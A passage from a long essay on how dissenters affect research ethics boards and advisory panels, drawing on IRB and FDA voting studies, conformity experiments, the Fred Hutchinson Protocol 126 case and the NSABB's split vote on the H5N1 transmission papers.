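$$\binom{14}{7}p^7(1-p)^7.$$

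This comes to 21% when $p$ is 0.5, 0.9% when it is 0.8, and about 1 in 6,000 when it is 0.9. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real members do not decide independently. Even so, a single lay or sceptical member will probably change few verdicts through her vote alone. To have much effect, she must persuade other members, get the board to attach a condition, or sit on a board that requires unanimity.

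By the same arithmetic, membership would matter most when votes are close, and a risky study that divides a board's scientists is much more likely to be decided by one or two votes than a routine study is. Averages over hundreds of mostly routine protocols would hide such an effect.

### Do financial ties affect votes?

Even a board with an ideal mix of professions could lean towards approval if its members take money from the companies whose studies they review. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed IRB members about their ties to industry, then repeated the survey some years later. MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships* reports that behaviour had improved by the second survey.

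| Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know whether their IRB had a policy on conflicts | 41% | 32% |
| Reported their conflicts to the IRB | 55% | 80% |
| Always left the room for a protocol on which they had a conflict | 38% | 68% |

The last two rows cover only members with conflicts. In the later survey, a quarter of these members said they had voted on a protocol in which they had a conflict, which the Common Rule forbids. This was also an improvement on the earlier survey. Members were reporting their own conduct, so the true share may well be higher.

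Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* describes a 2005 survey of IRB chairs at the most research-intensive medical institutions. A third of the boards did not require voting members to disclose their relationships with industry, and a quarter had no written policy for handling conflicts. A fifth of the chairs were not confident that their procedures identified these relationships.

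Ties to a department, as well as financial ties, can affect a member. Klitzman's *Members of the Same Club* (2011), an earlier paper from his interviews, includes an interviewee's account of a trainee doctor who sat on the IRB and told his own department's faculty what was wrong with their protocols. Colleagues on the board warned him that the department might not like it and told him he could recuse himself. He carried on, but recusing himself would have removed a critic from the review.

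None of this shows how members with ties voted. IRBs don't have to record votes by name, which makes the question hard to study. It is easier to study in the FDA's advisory committees, where members' votes and many of their financial interests are public. These panels of outside experts advise the agency on matters such as whether to approve a drug or medical device.

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found only a weak relationship between FDA drug advisers' disclosed interests and their votes. Excluding every adviser with a conflict would not have reversed the majority at any of the meetings they studied. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) found that advisers with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to favour that company, while those with ties to several competing companies did not show the same bias.

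Pham-Kanter's distinction makes sense, since an adviser who works for five rival companies gains little by pleasing one of them. It also means that just counting the members with industry ties is a poor way to measure bias. Lurie's result is what one would expect if ties change some votes but most decisions are not close.

Both studies are observational. A company may hire an expert because she already thinks well of its drug, in which case the payment didn't cause her vote. FDA advisers also do a different job from IRB members. They judge evidence after people have taken the drug in trials, the agency can reject their advice, and their votes are public. IRB members with ties to companies might be more biased, because nobody outside the board is watching, or less biased, because a trial is worth less to a company than permission to sell a drug.

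### Are lay members just decoration?

A critic of lay membership could make a fairly strong case from this evidence. Community members seldom lead a review, mostly comment on consent forms, and may be absent from the meeting. Klitzman summarises a survey by Sengupta and Lo (2003) of 32 lay and unaffiliated members from 11 boards, in which 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. Lack of education does not explain this, since 72% held advanced degrees. Hansen and colleagues feared that outnumbered outsiders on animal committees become little more than a "public witness" to researchers' decisions.

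This argument is flawed because it compares lay members with the few people who do most of the talking. The recordings show that most of the doctors and scientists on a board are also quiet on most protocols, so if silence makes a member decorative, most of the board is too. Community members did comparatively well when they had no assigned role, as is the case for most members during most of the meeting.

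How people defer to expertise may also depend on the kind they have themselves. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analysed nearly 659,000 words spoken by voting members at 49 meetings. After adjusting for other factors, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, while other non-physicians spoke 213 fewer. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men. The biostatisticians weren't physicians either, but they had a recognised job on the panel that physicians could not easily do for them.

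Defenders of lay membership reply that boards get little from lay members because they do little to prepare and support them, and some evidence supports this. Most community members in Klitzman's study received hardly any orientation, and one person remembered being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing". Only a few rich institutions did much better. One with 220 board members had hired a full-time person to find, train and keep them. In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 78% of respondents wanted more education.

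The members in that survey also wanted more lay members on boards and fuller roles for them, according to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*. Sengupta thought a board's culture would change only if its scientists responded differently to lay members, and she wanted chairs to help make that happen. Gordon, the chair who objected to confining lay members to consent forms, admitted that chairs tend to listen to whoever is loudest. He recommended that chairs invite questions from community members and give them time to understand the answers.

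Assigned roles look like the most promising of these remedies, but the recordings suggest that boards should choose the role carefully. Making a lay member the primary reviewer of a complicated drug trial may leave her less active than if she had no assignment. A board might do better to ask her to report on a question she can answer, such as whether she would want a relative to accept the trial's risks, and to have a scientist report separately on the design.

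Training would help lay members follow the science and challenge it, but after several years of training and meetings they may also come to see research much as the scientists do. The members in Sengupta and Lo's study had served for 8.4 years on average. Adding lay members might be a better remedy than giving each one more training, because a board could then have both new and experienced lay members.

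These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly about how members feel and how much they speak. A board can check without much effort whether some of its members go unheard. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends reviewing minutes or recordings for members whose views are regularly missing, and surveying members on whether their colleagues listen to them. It warns that an attendance list can't show this, and that a short discussion may only mean that the study was simple.

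Researchers could test whether lay members change boards' decisions by giving mock protocols, as GAO suggested, to boards that differ in the number and role of their lay members. Plous and Herzog persuaded 50 animal research committees to take part in a similar study more than twenty years ago.

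## What difference does one dissenter make?

A lone dissenter's vote will seldom change the outcome, and her colleagues may ignore her arguments, as the other Tuskegee advisers did in 1969. Any effect she has will probably come before the vote. Her objection may make it easier for colleagues to admit their own doubts, bring out a fact that only she knows, or make the board think for longer. Psychologists have studied these effects in laboratories, mostly with students, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

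### Breaking a unanimous majority

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Asch seated seven to nine male college students together and had them say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the group and answered after hearing most of them.

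People who compare Asch's lines on their own make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but his 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the majority, while a few did nearly every time. A single opponent hardly affected the subjects, but they erred on 13.6% of trials when facing two opponents and 31.8% when facing three. More opponents made little further difference.

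Asch then gave the subject a partner who answered correctly, and errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the partner chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. When the partner's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by only about a third.

Much of the partner's value therefore seems to come from breaking the unanimity. If the same is true of ethics boards, a member who raises a weak objection could still help a colleague raise a strong one.

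The effect depended on whether the partner held out. With a truthful partner, 18 of 27 subjects resisted the majority completely. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, the subjects gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. When he left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A board member who objects and then withdraws the objection to keep the peace may leave other doubters about as isolated as before.

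Asch also found that everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so. Surveys that ask board members whether they feel pressure to agree may therefore be unreliable, because the members who conform most may not realize how often they do.

Other researchers have replicated the basic result many times, usually finding a somewhat smaller effect. *The power of social influence* cites a review by Bond and Smith of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. A Japanese study of 40 men also found 25%, and a Bosnian study found 35%. In another Japanese experiment, with only 16 women and 10 men, the women conformed but the men did not. The Bosnian students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. This suggests pressure could be stronger on a board of colleagues than among strangers.

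These results call for caution for two reasons. First, *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that people usually present Asch's experiments as a story about conformity, even though roughly 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. Second, the risks of a protocol are uncertain in a way that the length of a line is not, so a member who changes her mind after hearing six doctors may be learning something from them. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* notes that Lalancette and Standing got mixed results when they replaced the lines with a more ambiguous task. The experiments therefore support the claim that one ally makes it easier to dissent, but they don't show how many board members keep quiet about real doubts.

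### Facts that only one member knows

A board can also make the wrong decision because its members know different things and don't share them. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which the best choice becomes clear only when members pool what they know.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. Each of three members knows all of B's strengths but only two of A's, one that everybody knows and one that only she knows. Each member therefore prefers B. If they share everything they know, they will find that A has more strengths.

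Stasser and Titus (1985) used this kind of set-up in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* to test whether group members share everything they know. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the information among the members, fewer than a quarter did. The discussions mostly went over what everyone already knew.

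This can happen even if nobody hides anything. Suppose each of three members has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know will come up with probability $1 - 0.5^3$, or about 88%, while a fact that only one knows will come up half the time. The gap grows with the size of the board, because more people can mention a fact that everyone knows.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A long discussion may therefore achieve very little if members repeat the summary they have all read.

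Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps to bring out unshared facts. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did significantly better, even when nobody initially preferred the right candidate, and better still when one member did.

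Asch likewise found that a dissenter can improve other people's judgment even when the dissenter is wrong. But disagreement does not always help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues noted that Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from it in their experiment. The experimenters also designed these tasks to have a correct answer that the group could reach by pooling facts, whereas members of a real board may share every fact and still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking.

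The result still matters for how boards run their meetings, because disagreement can't bring out unshared facts if the members never discuss the study, as at Johns Hopkins, or if only the primary reviewer has read the file.

### Real objections and assigned ones

A board can easily ensure that someone objects by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the proposal whatever she believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real dissent.

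Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed group members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups, a third person argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The wording of the argument was identical in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

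Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, while those who faced a real dissenter were more likely to consider other views. One possible reason is that people don't have to worry about persuading a devil's advocate, who may not believe the argument.

In a second experiment, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own view, which could match the assigned position, conflict with it, or be unknown. The researchers also counted the solutions that participants proposed and rated their quality. The real dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. The comparison with the first kind is the most telling, because this person believed the arguments and still had less effect when the experimenter had assigned the role.

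These experiments measured what individuals thought and proposed, so they don't show that a board with a devil's advocate would approve more unsafe studies than one with a real sceptic, or that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic. An assigned critic could still help on a board where six members copy the first, because the critic would have to read the protocol.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups draw up plans for a complex task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people build a second case on opposite assumptions and debate the two. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Because the study compared two structured methods, it can't show that either is better than an ordinary discussion, but it suggests that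 careful criticism takes time.

### Voting one at a time

In Asch's experiments, the subject heard most of the group's answers before giving their own. When a committee votes aloud around the table, the last members to vote are in a similar position. The FDA's advisory committees used to vote this way. In guidance published in August 2008, the FDA recommended that all members vote at the same time, because later voters might follow earlier ones. The members explain their votes afterwards.

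In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used voting records from before and after the change to estimate how much advisers followed one another. They concluded that a substantial share were willing to set aside their own assessment and go along with earlier votes. Advisers who hear the same evidence should often agree anyway, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of how they would have voted independently, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

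Even a modest tendency to follow earlier voters could make a board much more likely to approve an unsafe protocol. Suppose that fifteen members consider such a protocol, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they vote independently, the chance of a majority for approval is 5%. Now suppose that they vote in turn, and that the other thirteen copy the first two if those two agree and vote independently if they don't. The first two will both be wrong 9% of the time, and the board will then approve the protocol. It will also sometimes approve the protocol when the first two disagree, which brings the total chance of approval to about 12%.

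Simultaneous voting keeps earlier votes from swaying members, but they have usually heard one another's opinions by the time they vote. Members of an ethics board can still follow the primary reviewer's recommendation. Collecting each member's opinion in writing before the discussion would further reduce members' influence on one another.

### How often is a sceptic in the room?

All of this assumes that somebody at the meeting is inclined to object. If a share $r$ of the people eligible for a board are sceptical members, and the $n$ people at a meeting are independent draws from that pool, the chance that at least one is sceptical is

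$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

The table assumes $r = 0.2$, or one eligible person in five, because nobody has measured the share. The last column shows the chance that a sceptic has an ally.

| Members present | At least one sceptic | At least two sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 96% | 83% |
| 8 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |

The first two rows could describe the same board of fifteen, with everyone present or with only a quorum. The last two could describe the smallest lawful IRB, which has five members. When only three of them attend, the meeting has no sceptic about half the time and two only about one time in ten. If Asch's results carry over, the last column matters as much as the middle one, because a sceptic without an ally may say nothing.

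The person who picks the members usually works for the institution and is affected by the choice, so real appointments aren't independent draws. If the institution is half as likely to appoint a sceptic as anyone else, the sceptics' share of the board falls from 20% to about 11%. The chance of having at least one sceptic at a meeting of eight then drops from 83% to 61%, and at a meeting of three from 49% to 30%.

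Members of the same board also tend to resemble one another, since boards often recruit by word of mouth and members recommend people they get on with. Suppose that half of all institutions have no sceptics on their boards, while at the other half two members in five are sceptical. The average is still one in five, but only about 50% of meetings of fifteen will include a sceptic, compared with 96% if members were drawn independently. Boards without sceptics will still have none if they add more members from the same circle.

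Sceptics may also be more likely to leave. A member who loses every argument has little reason to volunteer for another term, and the institution may not ask her to stay if it finds her difficult. But appointments need not be random. A chair who recruits two sceptics and schedules meetings when both can attend will do better than any row of the table.

### The objections to Protocol 126

The board at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle had several sceptics in the 1980s, and at first they won. For their Seattle Times article *Patients never knew the full danger of trials they staked their lives on*, Wilson and Heath (2001) reconstructed what happened from more than 100 interviews and 10,000 pages of documents.

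The center, known as "The Hutch", was a pioneer of bone-marrow transplants for leukemia. Up to half of the patients who received marrow from a matched sibling developed graft-versus-host disease, an immune reaction that was sometimes fatal. Three of the center's doctors, E. Donnall Thomas, John Hansen and Paul Martin, wanted to prevent it by using antibodies to kill the T-cells in the donated marrow. They called the experiment Protocol 126.

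The review committee considered the study in January 1981. Most of its eleven members worked for the center. Members objected that animal tests had been inadequate and that the doctors wanted to enrol relatively healthy patients, some of whom had a 60% chance of a lasting cure from a standard transplant. Michael Kennedy, a specialist in this kind of research, thought the new marrow might need T-cells to take hold. Others thought T-cells helped stop the cancer from returning. The committee refused to approve the study.

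In April, three months after the study failed an earlier vote, the committee approved a revised version. The minutes don't include a reason, and Kennedy said that the doctors had never dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee's membership had changed between the two votes, and Kennedy was no longer on it, according to The Seattle Times' *Questions and answers about 'The Hutch'* (2001). It isn't clear why he left.

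The committee also didn't know that the three researchers held stock in Genetic Systems, a company that acquired the rights to three of the eight antibodies in the experiment.

The first stage had little effect, so the researchers proposed a stronger treatment and more patients. In April 1983 Robert Bruce, a cardiologist on the committee, asked for strict criteria for stopping the study, because another study had linked one of the antibodies to unexpected cancers. The new stage went ahead that May. The Seattle Times' *Uninformed Consent* (2001) found no evidence that anyone had told the 1983 members about the broader objections of 1981, so each new group of sceptics apparently had to start over.

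That September the center formed a new board with Henry Kaplan, a cancer doctor at another Seattle hospital, as its chairman. John Pesando, a researcher at the center, joined him. Kaplan asked Thomas about the rumours of financial interests. Thomas denied any conflict and told the board that it had an obligation "to assist us and not impede our research". Kaplan then asked the center's president, Robert Day, for an independent scientific review. Day refused, saying a review would cost too much and reveal secrets to competitors.

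In January 1984 the board learned that two patients' transplants had failed to take hold, which normally happened in 1% of transplants between matched siblings. Day again refused an outside review, but he agreed to keep the patients with the best prospects out of the experiment. Twenty years later Martin, who ran the study, told a court that Day had never passed this on, according to The Seattle Times' *'The Hutch' begins presenting defense* (2004). If so, the one concession the board won may not have protected any patients.

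Of the 20 people who joined the study between June 1983 and March 1984, at least seven died of graft failure. Over the whole experiment, which lasted until 1993, at least 83 of 85 patients died. Many had advanced cancer and would have died anyway, but the newspaper attributed at least 20 of the deaths to the treatment. Martin later called this stage "a bad idea".

### What happened to the objectors?

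The center did not renew Pesando's contract when it ended in 1987. Wilson and Heath (2001) give two explanations in *He saw the tests as a violation of 'trusting, desperate human beings'*. Pesando blamed his clashes with Thomas, and said Thomas had asked him, "Who the hell are YOU to question what we do here?" Rainer Storb, who had recruited Pesando, said that he brought in no grants and was reluctant to share data. Storb had opposed Protocol 126 from the start, so he had no obvious motive to defend it, though both explanations could be true.

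Kaplan and Storb objected too, and both went on to successful careers. But Kaplan worked at another hospital and Storb was one of the center's founders, whereas Pesando needed the support of the people he was criticising. These three careers fit the idea that dissent is more dangerous for some members than for others, though they can't prove that the center punished it. Pesando said that the board had asked for an outside review because it expected to give way eventually to those "who controlled our lives, careers and salaries".

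When OPRR, OHRP's predecessor, investigated in the 1990s, it found Pesando's complaint unsubstantiated and blamed the board for not doing more. The criticism is fair in that the board could legally have suspended the study, but the investigators did not interview Pesando, Kaplan or any other board member. A Washington state commission did interview the two men, and closed the case in January 1998 without taking action.

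### The center's reply and the verdict

The center rejected the newspaper's account in *Research center responds to Times stories* (The Seattle Times, 2001). It said that OPRR had found no material failures to follow federal policies for protecting patients, and that doctors around the world now used T-cell depletion. It also said that Genetic Systems held no patent on the products in the trials and that the potential market was too small for anyone to profit. The newspaper answered that other hospitals removed only some of the T-cells, and that a company could profit from licensed antibodies without holding the main patent.

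In September 2001, a panel set up by the center's trustees found that the institution complied with the law but had room for improvement (Andersen, *Panel*, Associated Press). The panel did not examine the disputed experiments.

In July 2004, OHRP found that one stage of Protocol 126 had begun before the board approved it. A patient received a transplant on 17 June 1985, and final approval came on 21 June. OHRP also found that the board had used the faster review procedure for a change too large to qualify. But it could not substantiate the allegations that the board had failed to ensure patients knew the risks, or that the board had lacked an unaffiliated member.

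The families of five patients sued, and the trial began in February 2004. The judge dismissed their fraud claim because there was too little evidence that the research would have led to a product that benefited Genetic Systems. According to The Seattle Times' *Uninformed Consent*, in April the jury found in the center's favour on four of the deaths and found it negligent in the fifth, that of David Yingling. The judge had ruled before the trial that the center was negligent in Yingling's case, in which a laboratory accident had destroyed most of the donated marrow.

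ABA Journal's *When Clinical Trials Fail* reports that the jury thought the families hadn't proved that more information would have changed the patients' decisions. Several jurors told the families' lawyer they thought the patients would have accepted extra risk for a better chance of a cure.

The verdict counts in the center's favour, and experts from other leading hospitals testified that they had been doing similar research. But the jury had to decide whether the patients consented and whether the research met the standards of the time, whereas a board has to decide whether a study should start and whether it should continue.

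The objectors had a strong case on the second of these by January 1984. At the normal failure rate of 1%, the chance of two or more failures among twenty patients would have been under 2%. A statistician testified for the families that the study should have stopped at the second failure. Martin testified that he carried on because he believed the treatment would save more lives than it took.

### When the dissenter is wrong

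Thomas argued that the board's questions were delaying work on problems that were killing children and young adults. He was wrong about the board's duty, but delay can kill people. While Protocol 126 was under way, Storb was testing a two-drug combination against graft-versus-host disease at the same center. The combination raised survival at eighteen months from 55% to 80%. If a board's delay had kept a hundred patients from getting that treatment, about 25 more of them would have died within eighteen months.

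Thomas's career shows how a reasonable sceptic can be wrong. Most researchers gave up on bone-marrow transplants in the 1960s because patients kept dying. Thomas continued, but only six of the 54 leukemia patients he treated between 1969 and 1974 were cured. A sceptical board member could have made a good case for stopping. By 2001, people credited the procedure with saving more than 150,000 lives.

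Dissent can also make people more stubborn. Nemeth's participants responded to a devil's advocate by finding new reasons for what they already believed, and the researchers in Seattle seem to have treated the board's questions as an attack. Once a board has split into supporters and opponents of a study, members may defend their side instead of considering new results. Hansen testified that his team had spent two years on safety tests before starting, according to The Seattle Times' *Protocol showed great promise, Hutch Center researcher testifies* (2004). After that much testing, a researcher may see a request for more as mere obstruction.

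The harm a mistaken dissenter does depends on her power. Suppose each of fifteen members wrongly opposes a good study 2% of the time, independently of the others. If the board requires unanimity, as about a quarter of boards did in the 1970s, it will block 26% of good studies. If a single objection instead requires the researcher to answer in writing before a majority vote, the same mistakes will delay 26% of good studies and block almost none. But a dissenter who is right can still lose under that rule, as the members who objected to Protocol 126 did.

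## How did a divided panel decide on the bird flu transmission studies?

The patients in Protocol 126 could refuse to take part, even if nobody had told them everything they needed to know. When researchers work on a virus that might cause a pandemic, most of the people at risk live outside the laboratory and are not asked for their consent.

In March 2012 an American advisory panel split 12 to 6 over publishing the results of one of two studies in which researchers had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers had already done the experiments, and nobody had asked a comparable panel beforehand whether they should.

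### What the researchers made

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). They had probably caught it directly from birds, and it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people.

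Fouchier called his result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He made it to find out whether respected virologists were right that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. If health officials knew which changes in the virus to look for, they could act quickly when those changes appeared in wild or farmed birds. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that he took the risk of terrorism seriously but thought terrorists had much easier options.

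A risk like this is hard to judge because the chance of disaster is small and the possible harm is enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that a study has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths, although the study will almost certainly end without incident. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths for the first and 10 for the second. Neither can point to a track record that would show which estimate is right.

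### Who reviewed the work before it began?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. It requires institutions that do genetic engineering with its support to have an institutional biosafety committee, a local group that checks whether laboratories can do this work safely. Kawaoka's university therefore needed one. Fouchier's laboratory also came under Dutch safety rules.

In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the advisory panel, NSABB, later approved of the containment, training and health programmes at both laboratories. It also noted that federal agencies had inspected the laboratories under the programme that controls the most dangerous pathogens. The document does not mention any decision by a local biosafety committee, so it is unclear what those committees discussed.

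Even a diligent biosafety committee would mostly have asked whether the laboratory could contain the virus. It could have answered yes without deciding whether anyone should create the virus or publish the details. An animal research committee would have considered the treatment of the ferrets, and an IRB had no role because the studies had no human subjects.

This division of labour has lasted. In 2025, after NIH began listing biosafety committees' members and minutes, the pandemic researcher Laura Kahn told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the listings were only a start. She wanted procedures to screen out proposals whose risks outweighed their benefits.

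*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that in June 2007 the panel proposed a system for reviewing research that someone could misuse, and that it was still waiting for an official response more than four years later, in late 2011. At that time, according to Epstein, the United States had no general policy on research that could create or enhance a pandemic pathogen.

### A unanimous vote to withhold the details

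The panel was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). It has 25 voting seats for specialists in fields such as microbiology, public health and law enforcement, and 15 federal bodies send non-voting members, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. It had no legal power to stop or change a paper.

Fouchier had submitted his manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the members mainly feared deliberate misuse and worried less, at least at first, that other laboratories would repeat the work and have an accident.

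Under the board's plan, vetted experts with a legitimate need would still get the details. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the information securely.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause research on bird flu transmission for 60 days. They later extended the pause to about a year. It was voluntary, and the researchers whose work was in dispute decided when to end it.

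### Why did the board split?

In February the researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers. The NSABB met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions, question the researchers and hear a classified security briefing.

All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. Twelve recommended communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but "not as currently written", because they wanted scientific clarifications first. The other six opposed communicating that material at all. News reports often describe the 12–6 vote as support for full publication, omitting the condition that the paper be clarified first.

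The majority thought that none of the modified viruses in Fouchier's paper was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that some of them were, and that the paper could therefore help someone cause great harm in the near future. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had used a less dangerous form of the virus.

The panel members also disagreed about how soon anyone could use the results. Because of new information about H5N1 in the field, the majority thought the results could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine stocks. They also feared other countries would think the United States was hiding information they needed. The minority replied that wild viruses might change in other ways, so looking for the changes found in the studies could distract officials from more important ones. They added that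 existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible flu in time to stop it from spreading.

Both arguments about benefits are plausible. The minority's is stronger in the short term, because a list of mutations to look for is of little use to a country that cannot test enough birds. But surveillance can improve, and a paper stays useful for decades. The dispute about what the viruses could do matters more, because if the majority was right, most of the extra danger in Fouchier's paper disappears.

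The options had also changed since December. Officials had concluded that they could not set up secure sharing quickly, if at all. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that they essentially ruled out redaction, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. Some of the 12 might still have preferred redaction. The papers and the evidence had changed too, so the votes alone can't show how many members had become less worried about the research.

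The six dissenters supported one paper and opposed the other, which suggests that they were exercising judgment rather than opposing all research of this kind. Each also had five allies, unlike Stollerman, who was isolated on the Tuskegee panel.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. After the meeting he sent a six-page letter to the rest of the board and to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. The letter leaked in April. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it in detail, but Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News.

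Osterholm believed that the choice of agenda and speakers was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He did not accuse NIH of a sinister motive. He thought its officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits. His main complaints were these:

- The experts who discussed whether other people could repeat the work did the same type of research, so the board's decision would affect them.
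- Nobody who worked on H5N1 surveillance and control in the field tested the claim that the results would help.
- The security briefing did not cover irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work without proper precautions, and was one of the most "useless" he had ever heard.
- The board saw no data on whether the results would help anyone develop vaccines or drugs.

He also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about another, similar result that was not in the paper, so the board would soon face the same question again.

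Patterson rejected the charge in a letter dated 25 April, summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said NIH had wanted only a rigorous discussion, and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda it sent members on 21 March. She also said that officials from the Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented surveillance and control, and that several agencies had given the security briefing, which many members told her was "thorough and helpful".

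Osterholm also said he had tried to get senior flu experts invited, while Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him.

Patterson's answers on surveillance and the briefing are reasonable, though an official at headquarters may not know what a poor country's veterinary service can do. Her answer on the experts' interests is weaker. She said the government had chosen the board's members, who were experts themselves, for their impartiality. That is a good reason to trust the members, but they still depended on outside speakers for some of their facts.

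Francis Collins, NIH's director, called the NSABB an independent expert committee in his 19 April statement on the review. Its members may well have been independent, but NIH had funded the studies and its staff had planned the meeting. At Tuskegee, too, the agency running the study supplied the advisers with information. The NSABB's vote was 12–6, and would have been a 9–9 tie if three members of the majority had voted the other way, but nobody has shown that NIH's choice of speakers changed that many votes.

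The only other dissenter CIDRAP News named was Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, who said Osterholm's letter raised "very valid points". Her vote shows that a non-scientist could take a position on a highly technical dispute, but one vote can't show how much her background mattered.

The NSABB handled its dissent better than the other committees in these cases. Its published findings give the vote count and the minority's reasons in full, without naming the six dissenters. Readers can therefore compare the two sides' arguments, which they could not do with the summary of the 1969 Tuskegee meeting. But the findings cover only the arguments about the papers. Osterholm's criticism of how NIH had run the meeting became public because someone leaked his letter.

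### Moving the decision to before the experiment

At the end of March 2012 the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. It covered federally funded work with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The policy left the decision with the agency that wanted the research, which had to assess a proposal's risks and benefits and could refuse to fund it. Epstein notes that the policy would have applied to the ferret studies if it had existed when the researchers proposed them.

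In 2013 the health department added a review above NIH for some H5N1 proposals, partly to reduce that conflict of interest. It later extended the review to another bird flu. In 2014 the White House issued rules on how universities and other institutions should oversee dual-use research.

That October, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

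A new review framework let the health department resume funding in December 2017. The department's review could block a proposal, but the funding agency still decided whether to fund any it approved. One of the framework's main principles was that researchers should create a dangerous pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic, because otherwise the research might be the only way the pathogen could ever threaten anyone.

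The framework's reviewers were fairly strict, but they saw only four proposals in seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But even if only a third of them were right, most of this research was probably going ahead without the special review.

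Whoever decides which proposals need review therefore has much of the power over approval. NIH decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the department's review, and critics attacked that decision after the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH has said this project could not have produced the pandemic virus. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make the decision under the policy's wording, which required subjective judgments.

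The 2024 policy brought dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens under one set of rules and kept a high-level review for the most dangerous proposals. It also dropped the "credible source" principle, which Epstein considers an important loss.

### The position in late 2026

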